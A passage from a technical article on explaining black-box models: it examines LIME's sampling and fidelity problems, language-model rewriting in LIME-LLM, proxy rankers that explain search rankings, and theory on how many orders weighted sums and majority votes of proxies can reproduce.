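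This problem affects LIME for text less because LIME draws the number of words to delete uniformly from 1 to d, the number of distinct words in the text. With 29 distinct words and 5,000 samples, about 170 samples lose exactly one word. Mardaoui and Garreau also point out that the penalty is negligible at the default settings for texts with a few dozen distinct words.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues draw samples close to the original image more often and weight all samples equally. They keep each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. They prove that this gives the same attributions as LIME when the number of samples grows without limit, and report that it needs far fewer samples in practice. At a width of 0.25, though, nearly every sample would be the unchanged image, so the user would also need a wider kernel.

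Running LIME twice can reveal sampling noise but not low fidelity, because with enough samples every run on the "exactly one present" rule would give both features a weight of zero.

### Unnatural inputs

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and fits its surrogate mostly to such fragments. A classifier trained on complete sentences may behave differently on them. If its outputs on the fragments are erratic, the surrogate fits them badly. If they are regular but unlike its outputs on normal text, the surrogate may have a high R² on its own samples and still mislead a user who wants to know how the classifier treats real reviews.

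Images have a similar problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the distance between a LIME sample and the original was about 70% of the original's length, with each image treated as a vector of pixel values. The explanation also depends on what replaces a missing patch, such as black, a blur or an average colour.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces deletion with rewriting by a language model. The method first chooses which words to mask. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, then fills the masked places and must leave the other words unchanged. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the samples and change it in the other half. When the aim is to change the label, the prompt forbids synonyms of important masked words, because the model might otherwise replace "terrible"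 with "poor", which is fluent but leaves the label unchanged.

The method uses 20 samples per explanation, one text for each choice of masked words. It weights each text by its similarity to the original in both wording and meaning, then fits a linear surrogate as LIME does. An earlier method, LLiMe, also used a language model but let it paraphrase freely. Mihaila and colleagues argue that a paraphrase changes too many things at once for a linear model to isolate the effect of one word.

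They tested the method on BERT-based classifiers, with 50 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains positive and negative statements, CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts. They used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label.

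The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a method gives a marked word a higher attribution than an unmarked one. Random attributions would score 0.5. The comparison included Partition SHAP, which is related to Kernel SHAP, and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
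| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues describe its lead over LIME as 34% to 135%, but the larger figures are due in large part to LIME's strangely low scores. Its 0.255 on CoLA is much worse than chance. Reversing LIME's order of words would have given 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both above LIME-LLM. Sampling noise probably didn't cause the low scores, because LIME's averages over 30 random seeds have confidence intervals of ±0.003 or less. On SST-2, LIME-LLM leads Integrated Gradients by 0.016, which could be chance with 50 texts. On a second measure, which gives more credit for concentrating on the marked words, Integrated Gradients did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2 and slightly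 better on HateXplain.

The score also depended on the language model. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose to 0.659 on HateXplain but fell to 0.544 on CoLA. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

ROC-AUC here measures agreement with human annotators, although Mihaila and colleagues call these results improvements in fidelity. A classifier may rely on words that no annotator would mark, and a faithful surrogate would then score badly. The experiment makes fluent perturbations look promising, but it doesn't establish that they make the surrogate match the classifier more closely.

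Rewriting also causes a problem that deletion doesn't. When "bad" is masked, the surrogate's input for it is zero whether the language model wrote "great" or "long" in its place, so the attribution of "bad" partly reflects the replacements. And a sentence of 20 distinct words has 20 attributions to estimate, so a good fit to only 20 samples would prove little.

### The choice of neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods all fit a linear model to the black-box model around one input. The methods differ only in how they perturb the input and how they measure the error. Fluent rewrites, random deletions and small changes to pixel values each produce a different neighbourhood of the same input. The paper also proves that if the black-box model is too complex for the surrogate family, no explanation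 can be accurate on all of these neighbourhoods.

The theorem starts from the distance between the black-box model f and the family G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

Here ℓ is the error of g on input x, so d(f, G) is the worst error of the best simple model over all inputs. By the theorem, if a surrogate g* has an error of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because every member of G, including g*, has an error of at least d(f, G) on some input, so the largest error of g* is at least that high in any neighbourhood that contains this input.

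The proof requires that the surrogate and the black-box model f take the same kind of input, and that the error be zero only when the two agree throughout the neighbourhood. It holds for any set G of simple models and however the first neighbourhood was drawn. If f is in G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't rule out a single surrogate that matches f everywhere.

For the "not bad" classifier, the surrogate 2 − z₁ − z₂ is exactly right on the full text and on both one-word deletions. On the empty text it returns 2 where the classifier returns 0, a squared error of 4. A surrogate that always returns 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on all four versions, and no linear surrogate has a smaller worst-case error, so d(f, G) is 0.25. The first surrogate is better for a user who cares about single deletions, but the second is better for one who needs to limit the error on every version.

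The bad neighbourhood in the theorem can lie far from any input the user cares about, so Han and colleagues also compared the methods in practice, on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization and on applications for home equity loans. For 100 test cases per dataset, they changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved. A smaller movement meant a better result. The ranking of the methods depended on how the features were changed. LIME, Kernel SHAP and three similar methods did best when the features were set to zero, but two methods based on the model's gradient (its rate of change at the input) did best when random noise was added.

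Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the black-box model exactly if that model were simple enough. LIME and Kernel SHAP meet this standard for inputs that are either present or absent, such as words, but may not for continuous measurements. For example, if a model's output follows a sine wave that is zero both at the feature's actual value and at zero, setting the feature to zero doesn't change the output, so LIME can't detect the wave between the two points.

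*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a broader negative result about how much an explanation lets its reader rule out. It counts an explanation as informative only if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so the result depends on what the reader can already assume about the model.

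## How well can one simple ranker reproduce a whole ranking?

The first adaptations of LIME to search broke a ranking into single decisions. *EXS* (Singh and Anand, 2018) is a search engine with an "Explain" button next to each result. When a user clicks it, LIME makes 2,000 perturbed copies of that document and fits a linear classifier that separates the relevant copies from the irrelevant ones. A bar chart shows the words with the largest weights.

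Rankers output scores, not the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant", so EXS offers three ways to turn a score into a probability of relevance. Suppose the top five documents score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and an altered copy scores 0.75. The binary rule gives a probability of 1 to every copy that scores above the fifth document, so this copy gets 1. The score-based rule divides the copy's score by the top document's score, which gives 0.83. The rank-based rule divides the copy's rank by five and subtracts the result from one, which gives 0.40 because the copy would rank third. The surrogate's word weights can depend on which rule the user picks. LIRME, which Verma and Ganguly published in 2019, avoids this choice by fitting the raw scores.

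To explain why document A ranks above document B, EXS uses B's score as the threshold for relevance, and the surrogate shows which words keep A above it. For the query "rail strikes" and the neural ranker DRMM, the words that put one news article above another were "railway" and "union". But EXS alters only A, so it can't identify anything in B's text that makes B rank lower.

*EXS* illustrates the method with examples but doesn't test it systematically. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested EXS and LIRME on a neural ranker that adds up a separate score for each feature, so each feature's true contribution is known. They explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. None of the LIME variants they tried was faithful in all cases, and the results depended on the document's rank and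 the number of perturbations. They suspect that unbalanced samples are part of the problem. For some ranks, nearly all altered copies get the same label, so the surrogate has little to learn from.

### Why separate explanations don't add up

A correct explanation of every score may not explain the order. Suppose a news site ranks articles by the sum of a topic score and a recency score, and three articles all get 9 for topic but 3, 2 and 1 for recency. An explanation of any one article's score would give topic the most importance, yet recency alone determines the order. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) uses a similar three-item example to argue that an explanation of a ranking should give the most importance to the features that can change the order.

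*Rank-LIME* measures how much of a ranking's order such explanations recover. It reports that in early experiments, the features that explained single documents could not reliably reconstruct the ranking. Its main comparison uses the top ten documents for each of 50 queries. Each method assigns weights to eight words, and these weights are used to order the documents. Kendall's tau then measures how closely that order agrees with the black-box ranker's.

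| Black-box ranker | Random weights | EXS, averaged over documents | EXS, averaged over pairs | One fit to the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| T5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The average over pairs, which gives more weight to pairs far apart in the ranking, does better than the average over documents for all three rankers. Rank-LIME's single fit to the whole list does better still, but with only 50 queries, the lead of 0.05 on BM25 and BERT is not strong evidence. A tau of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order, and tau is only 0.61 even for BM25, whose formula is readable.

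### One simple ranker for each query

Singh and Anand's other approach looks for a simple ranker that reproduces the whole list, rather than explaining single documents. They had already tried one readable ranker for all queries, and its tau with the black-box rankers was between 0.27 and 0.46. In *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, a 2018 preprint that led to a 2020 conference paper, they instead fit a new explanation for each query. Each explanation consists of a simple ranker, whose formula is the same for every query, and up to ten words that they add to the query.

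The added words are supposed to show how the black-box ranker interprets the query. For "afghan flag", one ranker's words might be "war", "conflict" and "soldier", while another's might be "pole", "hoist" and "anthem". A user would see that the first ranker favours news about the war.

The simple ranker looks up what share of a document's words each query word makes up, and adds the logarithms of these shares. A small correction, called smoothing, keeps a missing word from making the total infinitely negative. Because the score is a sum with one term per word, the difference between two documents' scores is also a sum with one term per word. Singh and Anand put these terms in a matrix with a row for each candidate word and a column for each pair that the black-box ranker has ordered. For word w and the pair "A above B", the entry is

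P(w, AB) = s(w, A) − s(w, B)

where s(w, A) is the score that the simple ranker gives A for the word w. A positive entry means that the word favours the black-box ranker's order. To see whether a set of words gets a pair right, one adds up their entries in that column. If the sum is positive, the set covers the pair. The preference coverage of a set T is the number of pairs it covers:

PCov(T) = number of pairs AB for which Σ P(w, AB) > 0, summing over the words w in T

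The task is to find the set of at most ten words that has the highest coverage. If the matrix includes every pair and no sum is zero, this set also has the highest tau.

In this invented example, a ranker orders four articles, A, B, C and D, for the query "rail strikes". The two query words are equally common in all four, so only added words can separate the articles.

| Words | A above B | A above C | A above D | B above C | B above D | C above D | Pairs covered |
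|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| union | +5 | +2 | +6 | −3 | +1 | +4 | 5 |
| walkout | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| wages | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3 |
| freight | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| union + walkout | +5 | +4 | +8 | −1 | +3 | +4 | 5 |
| walkout + wages | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 6 |

"Walkout" and "wages" together reproduce the whole ranking, although neither does alone. With four words, anyone can check all the combinations by hand, but 1,000 candidate words form about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

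Singh and Anand state that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the matrix grows. If no word had a negative entry, a pair would be covered as soon as one chosen word favoured it, and the task would be to cover as many pairs as possible with a few words. That simpler task is a version of set cover, a classic NP-hard problem, and negative entries make it harder.

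They therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the word that raises coverage most. If words tie, it picks the one with the largest sum of positive entries. In the example, it starts with "union", which covers five pairs. No second word raises coverage, so the tie rule picks "walkout", whose positive entries add up to 8. With a limit of two words, the algorithm covers five of the six pairs and reaches a tau of 0.67, while the best two words have a tau of 1. With a third word, "freight", it covers all six.

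Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value if adding an item never lowers the objective and the objective is submodular, which means that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Preference coverage meets neither condition, so greedy search has no such guarantee here. In Singh and Anand's example, "medicine" covers three pairs alone but only two once "handle" is added. They present this as a failure of submodularity, but strictly it shows only that adding a word can lower coverage. In the matrix above, "freight" adds nothing to "union" alone but adds one pair to "union" and "walkout" together, which does violate submodularity.

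### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows which words a neural ranker effectively adds to a query, so Singh and Anand tested the method mainly on rankers whose added words were known. They used queries from a standard web search collection, with ten known added words per query.

RM3-10 takes ten words from the top ten documents of a first search, adds them to the query and ranks the documents again. EMB adds the ten words closest in meaning to the query, according to word embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings) trained on Wikipedia. DESM is a neural ranker that combines word matching with a comparison of embeddings. It doesn't add words to the query, so as a stand-in for its "true" words, Singh and Anand used the words closest to the query's embedding that also occur in the top 50 documents.

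Singh and Anand also varied the method's inputs. In the harder setting, the black-box ranker gives only an order, and the 1,000 candidate words come from the retrieved documents. In the easier setting, it also gives scores, which they use to narrow the candidates to 250. They first replace a word in a document with a meaningless one and keep the word as a candidate if the score falls. They then insert the remaining candidates into documents that lack them and keep those that raise the score most.

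| Ranker | Pairs used for fitting | Output available | Right words | Tau, top 10 | Tau, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM3-10 | Top ten only | Order | 13% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| RM3-10 | Top ten and random | Order | 58% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| RM3-10 | Top ten and sampled | Scores | 87% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| EMB | Top ten only | Order | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| EMB | Top ten and random | Order | 74% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
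| EMB | Top ten and sampled | Scores | 86% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| DESM | Top ten only | Order | 14% | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| DESM | Top ten and random | Order | 29% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| DESM | Top ten and sampled | Scores | 55% or 72% | 0.19 | 0.37 or 0.42 |

"Sampled" means that in each extra pair, one document tends to come from near the top of the list. The table includes both sets of results that the paper reports for DESM in the last setting.

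The 0.96 in the first row is a case of overfitting. Ten documents have only about 3.6 million possible orders, so a great many of the 2.6 × 10²³ sets of words will produce nearly the right order by accident. A set that fits the top ten's 45 pairs by accident will rarely fit 2,500 pairs. For the query "atypical squamous cells", RM3-10's added words included "tumor", "lesion", "genotype", "spindle" and "fibroblast". When Singh and Anand fitted only the top ten, the method chose "medicine", "positive", "clear", "different", "damage", "cytoplasm" and one word that RM3-10 had added, "fibroblast". With random pairs from further down the list, it found "atypical", "cell", "spindle" and "genotype".

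In the rows with scores, fidelity was not high even when the method found most of the right words. For RM3-10 and EMB, only the query and the added words affect the score, so the filter can remove every wrong candidate. The method then found 86% to 87% of the true words, and the rest were never among the candidates. Yet tau for the top ten was 0.58 and 0.63, so about one pair in five was still in the wrong order. For DESM, tau was 0.19, so about 41% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ordering.

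Singh and Anand blame the limited capacity of the simple ranker, whose formula can't combine the words as the black-box ranker does. The black-box ranker RM3-10, for example, scores a word by adding 0.4 times its share of the document to 0.6 times its share of the whole collection, then multiplies the scores of all the words. The simple ranker ignores the collection. Suppose both rankers score two 1,000-word documents on two added words, a common one that makes up 1% of the collection and a rare one that makes up 0.001%. Document A contains the rare word ten times and the common word never. Document B contains the rare word once and the common word ten times. RM3-10 gives A a score about six times as high as B's. If the simple ranker's smoothing adds one to each count, it compares 1 × 11 for A with 11 × 2 for B and puts B first, even though it uses the same two words.

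On RM3-10, the simple ranker reached 0.96 with mostly wrong words, so it can come close to the right order, but not with the words the black-box ranker actually uses. DESM is harder still because it also scores documents higher for words related to the query, and a surrogate that counts ten words misses most of these.

One remedy is a more flexible surrogate. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* combines the outputs of many ranking rules with a random forest, and acknowledges that such flexible models are harder to interpret. Singh and Anand suggest building several matrices from different simple rankers. They leave this to future work, and Lyu and Anand took it up in 2023.

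Singh and Anand give examples but no fidelity scores for DRMM, whose true words are unknown. The added words for "fidel castro" included "havana", "cuba", "medical" and "intestine", and the simple ranker put the second document above the fifth mainly because "intestine" was more prominent in the second. This kind of breakdown is easy to read but works only for pairs that the simple ranker orders correctly. Singh and Anand link "intestine" to Castro's illness and to DRMM's training on what they describe as news from 2004. That link is doubtful, because they also say the illness led him to hand over power in 2006.

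### When the search misses a better explanation

Low fidelity can also mean that a good explanation exists but the search failed to find it. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, measured this for rankers that use dozens of numerical features, such as a BM25 score or PageRank, which rates a page by the links pointing to it. Each explanation is a small set of features. Its validity is the tau between the original ranking and the one the black-box ranker produces when all the other features are masked. The method has no separate simple ranker, so a surrogate's formula can't be the cause of low validity.

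They also use a greedy algorithm to choose features from a matrix of features and document pairs. The version that performed best on the smaller of two datasets sets aside pairs that the chosen features already order correctly by a clear margin. It then picks the next feature to help with the remaining pairs, which makes it less likely to pick several features that carry the same information.

That dataset, MQ2008, has 46 features, so a computer can check all 15,180 sets of three. The table compares the best of these sets with sets of up to five features from other methods. It covers three rankers, one trained on single documents, one on pairs of documents and one on whole lists.

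| Features used | Single-document ranker | Pairwise ranker | Whole-list ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Five from Kernel SHAP on the top document | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Up to five from the greedy algorithm | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Best three | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The greedy algorithm does better than Kernel SHAP, but three well-chosen features do much better than the five features the greedy algorithm chooses. On MSLR, the larger dataset, the best three features had a validity of about 0.3, while the greedy algorithm reached at most 0.11. A poor result from a greedy search therefore doesn't prove that a ranking has no short explanation.

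These results are also evidence against explaining a ranking by adding up explanations of individual documents. For the pairwise and whole-list rankers, summing Kernel SHAP's attributions over the top five documents was not significantly better than using the top document alone. For one query, the features that explained the top document had a validity of only 0.27, while a greedily chosen set that included PageRank reproduced the entire order.

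A set of features can have high validity without being the only explanation. Singh and colleagues also ranked the documents using only the features that weren't chosen. For the pairwise ranker on MQ2008, the five chosen features gave a tau of 0.62, and so did the other 41. Many features carry overlapping information, so a short explanation may include just one of several groups of features that would have done equally well.

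### Newer rankers

All of these rankers predate the use of large language models for ranking. Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, applied a similar idea to five neural rankers, including some built on BERT and T5. They looked for an "equivalent query", a set of words for which BM25 returns nearly the same top ten documents as the neural ranker returns for the original query. This is harder than reordering a fixed list, because BM25 has to find the documents in the whole collection. For a question about the most popular food in Switzerland, one ranker's equivalent query included "vacherin" and another's included the stem "appenzel", both of which refer to Swiss cheeses.

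Their search can remove words as well as add them, and it can return to an earlier query when a line of changes stops helping. They measure fidelity by rank-biased overlap, which is higher when two lists share more documents, especially near the top. The search algorithm again made a large difference. With the original query, BM25's overlap with the neural rankers was 0.10 to 0.12. A greedy search raised it to about 0.22, and the more thorough search raised it to between 0.49 and 0.52, when the two lists shared roughly seven of their ten documents. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* calls the results modest and notes the long running time.

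Llordes and colleagues fit and score their queries on the same ten documents. Singh and Anand's method found mostly wrong words for RM3-10 under that condition. Nobody knows which words these neural rankers actually rely on, so the test can't rule out the same problem. Still, BM25 with the equivalent queries reached up to 96% of a neural ranker's score on a standard measure of search quality, so the words are useful for finding relevant documents whether or not the neural ranker relies on them.

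*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) had three language models rank fixed groups of news articles and compared the results with BM25. Tau was between 0.19 and 0.41 depending on the model, so BM25 ordered roughly 60% to 70% of article pairs the same way the language models did. Fitting extra words to each ranking, as Singh and Anand did, might raise these figures considerably. The paper concludes from the differences between the models that no single readable rule explains how they rank, but it compared them with only a few fixed rules.

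## In theory, what can several proxies reproduce that one cannot?

Singh and Anand's simple ranker did badly on DESM largely because a formula that counts words can't also measure similarity of meaning. A second simple ranker could measure that similarity. Lyu and Anand argue that the problem is general, because a neural ranker may place one document high for repeating the query words and another for using related words. A single formula may therefore not fit every pair.

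There are three ways to turn several proxies into one prediction: add up their scores, take a majority vote on each pair, or use different proxies for different inputs.

### Adding weighted scores

A weighted sum multiplies each proxy's score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

S(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + w_d s_d(x)

Here s₁ to s_d are the scores that d proxies give item x, and sorting the items by S, the weighted sum of these scores, gives the combined order. This order can differ from every individual proxy's order. Suppose one proxy scores articles A, B and C at 9, 7 and 1, which ranks them A, B, C. Another scores them at 1, 7 and 8, which ranks them C, B, A. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 14 and 9, so the combined order is B, A, C.

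Several proxies can reproduce more than a single one only if they measure different things, such as word matches and similarity of meaning. LIME's surrogates for text are weighted sums over words, so adding two of them gives another weighted sum over the same words, which LIME could have fitted directly.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the orders that a weighted sum can produce. He imagined an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes, where the attributes stay fixed and only the weights change. With one attribute, the judge can produce two orders, highest to lowest or the reverse, because Cover allows negative weights.

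With two scores, the weights w₁ and w₂ can be plotted as the coordinates of an arrow. As the arrow turns through a full circle, the items in each pair swap places twice, at the two opposite directions where their weighted totals are equal. Ten items have 45 pairs, so a full turn produces 90 swaps and 90 different orders.

For any number of scores, Cover proves the recurrence

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1)

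where Q(n, d) is the number of orders for n items and d scores. The starting values are Q(n, 1) = 2 and Q(2, d) = 2. To see why this holds, consider all the weights at which two given items tie. With two scores they form a line, with three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. These hyperplanes cut the space of weights into regions, and each region corresponds to one order. A new item can tie with each of the n existing items, which adds n hyperplanes, and each of these creates Q(n, d − 1) new regions. For ten items and three scores, this gives Q(9, 3) + 9 · Q(9, 2) = 1,094 + 9 × 72 = 1,742.

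| Number of scores | Possible orders of ten items | Share of all 3,628,800 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.048% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

These numbers agree with OEIS's *A087644*, a table in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that lists half of each count.

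Cover's count applies to points in general position, which he defines as having no three points on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This definition is slightly too weak. The corners of a square satisfy it but allow only eight orders, not the 12 that the formula gives for four items and two scores. Opposite sides of a square are parallel, so two pairs of items swap places at once. Such coincidences are common in word counts, which are small whole numbers, so real proxies may allow fewer orders than the table lists.

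A surrogate can be useful without reproducing the order exactly. About one in 430 random orders of ten items reaches a tau of 0.67. Weighting two proxies can produce at most 90 orders, so if the proxies are unrelated to the black-box ranking, the chance that some weighting reaches that tau is at most 90/430, or about 21%. With three unrelated proxies, an average of about four of the 1,742 orders they can produce would reach it by chance. Each added proxy makes a good fit easier to get and therefore weaker evidence. With nine, some weighting reproduces any order of ten items, so a perfect fit to one list would provide no evidence.

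The scores determine which orders a weighted sum can produce. In Cover's example, no weights can rank a point first or last if it lies inside a triangle formed by three others. Suppose four answers have accuracy and style scores of (10, 0), (0, 10), (0, 0) and (3, 3). A judge that favours balanced answers might rank the (3, 3) answer first, but no weighted sum can. Ranking the answers by their distance from an ideal point, such as (3, 3), would put it first. Cover shows that ranking by distance is equivalent to adding one more score, so two scores would allow up to 1,742 orders of ten items.

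### Cycles

A weighted sum is still a single score, so it can't reproduce verdicts that form a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A score that matched all three verdicts would need S(A) > S(B) > S(C) > S(A), which is impossible. Any single score, however complicated, therefore gets at most two of the three pairs right, for a tau of at most 0.33.

A ranked list never contains a cycle, so a single score can always reproduce it. When a simple ranker fails to reproduce a search engine's list, the cause is the ranker's formula or the choice of words. Judges that compare two answers at a time can produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score can reproduce.

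Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) note in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that if verdicts without ties contain a cycle of any length, they also contain a cycle of three items. Checking the 20 possible trios of six chatbots is therefore enough to tell whether a single score could match every verdict. A single score gets at least one pair wrong in each cycle, so if two cycles among the six chatbots have no pair in common, it gets at most 13 of the 15 pairs right.

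A single order matches some patterns much less well. One example is the Paley tournament on seven items, which belongs to a family of very evenly balanced patterns. (A tournament is a set of verdicts with one winner for every pair.) The items are numbered from 0 to 6 around a circle, and each beats the items one, two and four places further on. The best single order matches only 14 of the 21 pairs. For the Paley tournament on 43 items, the best order matches 543 of 903 pairs, or 60%, according to figures in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026).

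Alon proves in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* that for any pattern of pairwise verdicts on n items, some order agrees with at least a share 1/2 + c/√n of the verdicts, where c is a fixed positive number. For almost all large patterns, no order does much better. A judge's verdicts are unlikely to be that irregular, and how much the limit matters depends on how often those verdicts contain cycles.

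### Majority votes

A majority vote ignores the size of the scores. For each pair, it counts how many proxies place one item above the other and predicts the winner of that count. Three proxies with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce the whole cycle:

| Pair | ABC | BCA | CAB | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | Yes | No | Yes | 2–1 |
| B above C | Yes | Yes | No | 2–1 |
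| C above A | No | Yes | Yes | 2–1 |

Each of the three orders gets one pair wrong, a different pair in each case. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove that three orders can't produce a cycle in any other way. A correct majority on all three pairs requires six correct votes, and each order can supply at most two. If two orders were wrong about the same pair, the vote on that pair would fail.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger patterns. If three proxies reproduce every verdict by majority vote, each pair has at least two correct votes, so on average the proxies match the verdicts on at least two-thirds of pairs. For five proxies, the minimum is 60%. Meeting the two-thirds minimum doesn't guarantee that three proxies can reproduce a pattern, though. For 1,013 patterns on ten items, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan find that a larger group of orders can back every pair by a two-thirds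 majority, but no group of three reproduces the pattern.

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) showed that a majority vote over enough rankings can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences. The construction uses two rankings for each pair. For X to beat Y, the first ranking lists X, Y and then the remaining items, and the second lists the remaining items in reverse, followed by X and Y. With five items, the two rankings could be X, Y, P, Q, R and R, Q, P, X, Y. Both place X above Y, and they disagree on every other pair, so those votes cancel out.

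Doing this for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs takes n(n − 1) orders and gives the right result for each pair by two votes. With ten items, that means 90 orders and a majority of 46 to 44 on every pair. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extended the theorem to many voting rules besides simple majority, subject to a condition on the power of each voter.

Later work reduced the number of orders needed. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) lists the main bounds. Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 orders are enough, and Fiol lowered this to n − ⌊log n⌋ + 1 in 1992. *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (Erdős and Moser) had already given a better bound for large n, a constant times n/log n. Stearns also proved that some large patterns need more than 0.55 · n/log n orders, so only the constant can still be improved.

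A fixed number of orders can't reproduce every pattern of pairwise results once there are enough items. A hundred items have 4,950 pairs, which allow about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ patterns without ties. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order a hundred items, so nine orders give at most about 10¹⁴²² combinations. Nine orders therefore can't reproduce most of the patterns.

Three orders can reproduce every pattern on up to seven items, but they fail for 96 of the patterns on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that five orders are enough for up to 12 items but fail for some patterns on 22. Nobody yet knows the smallest number of items at which five orders fail.

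A majority vote of five rankings can exactly reproduce any set of pairwise results among ten chatbots, even results decided by coin toss. A perfect fit on a small leaderboard is therefore informative only if the rankings come from criteria someone chose beforehand, such as accuracy or length, or if the same proxies also predict new verdicts.

It can also be hard to find out whether a few orders are enough. For the Paley tournament on 23 items, Bachmeier and colleagues' solver ran for six weeks without determining whether five orders could reproduce it. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five orders cannot.

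Alon's result also implies that many of these votes are close. For almost all large patterns, the narrowest majority, as a share of the votes, is at most a constant divided by √n, no matter how many orders are used. Changing a few proxies could therefore reverse some verdicts.

When the black-box model returns a ranked list, voting on pairs can also produce a cycle, which a ranked list can't contain. One remedy is to use the Kemeny median, the order with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the proxies' orders. Finding it is NP-hard even for three proxies, but a computer can check every order of ten items.

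Lyu and Anand use a compromise between adding scores and counting votes. One of their rankers typically gives scores between 0 and 1, while another has a much larger range and could dominate a plain sum. They therefore take each ranker's margin, which is the difference between the scores it gives two documents, and apply tanh to it before adding the results. Tanh leaves small margins almost unchanged and turns large ones into nearly 1 or −1.

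Suppose three rankers give margins of +0.9, +0.8 and −5 for a pair. The plain sum is −3.3, so the third ranker decides the order. Applying tanh to each margin gives about +0.72, +0.66 and −1.00, which sum to +0.38, so the order follows the majority. But if the two positive margins were only 0.1 each, the sum after tanh would be about −0.80, and the third ranker would still decide the order.

### Choosing a proxy for each input

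The third approach uses one proxy for some inputs and another for the rest. This can succeed where a weighted sum fails completely. For example, the complaint classifier returned 1 when exactly one of "not" and "bad" was present, and no linear surrogate had an R² above 0 when the four combinations were equally common. Two surrogates that use only "bad" reach an R² of 1 if a rule chooses between them based on whether "not" is present. The surrogate for inputs without "not" returns 1 if "bad" is present and 0 if it isn't, and the surrogate for inputs with "not" returns the reverse.

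Selecting which proxy to use for each pair of answers can also reproduce a cycle of preferences with only two proxies. Suppose a judge prefers the shorter answer when one is more than twice as long as the other, and otherwise prefers the more accurate one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 250 |
| B | 2 | 160 |
| C | 1 | 100 |

A beats B and B beats C on accuracy, but C beats A because A is two and a half times as long. Two simple measures and a one-sentence rule explain all three verdicts, but no single score can, because the verdicts form a cycle.

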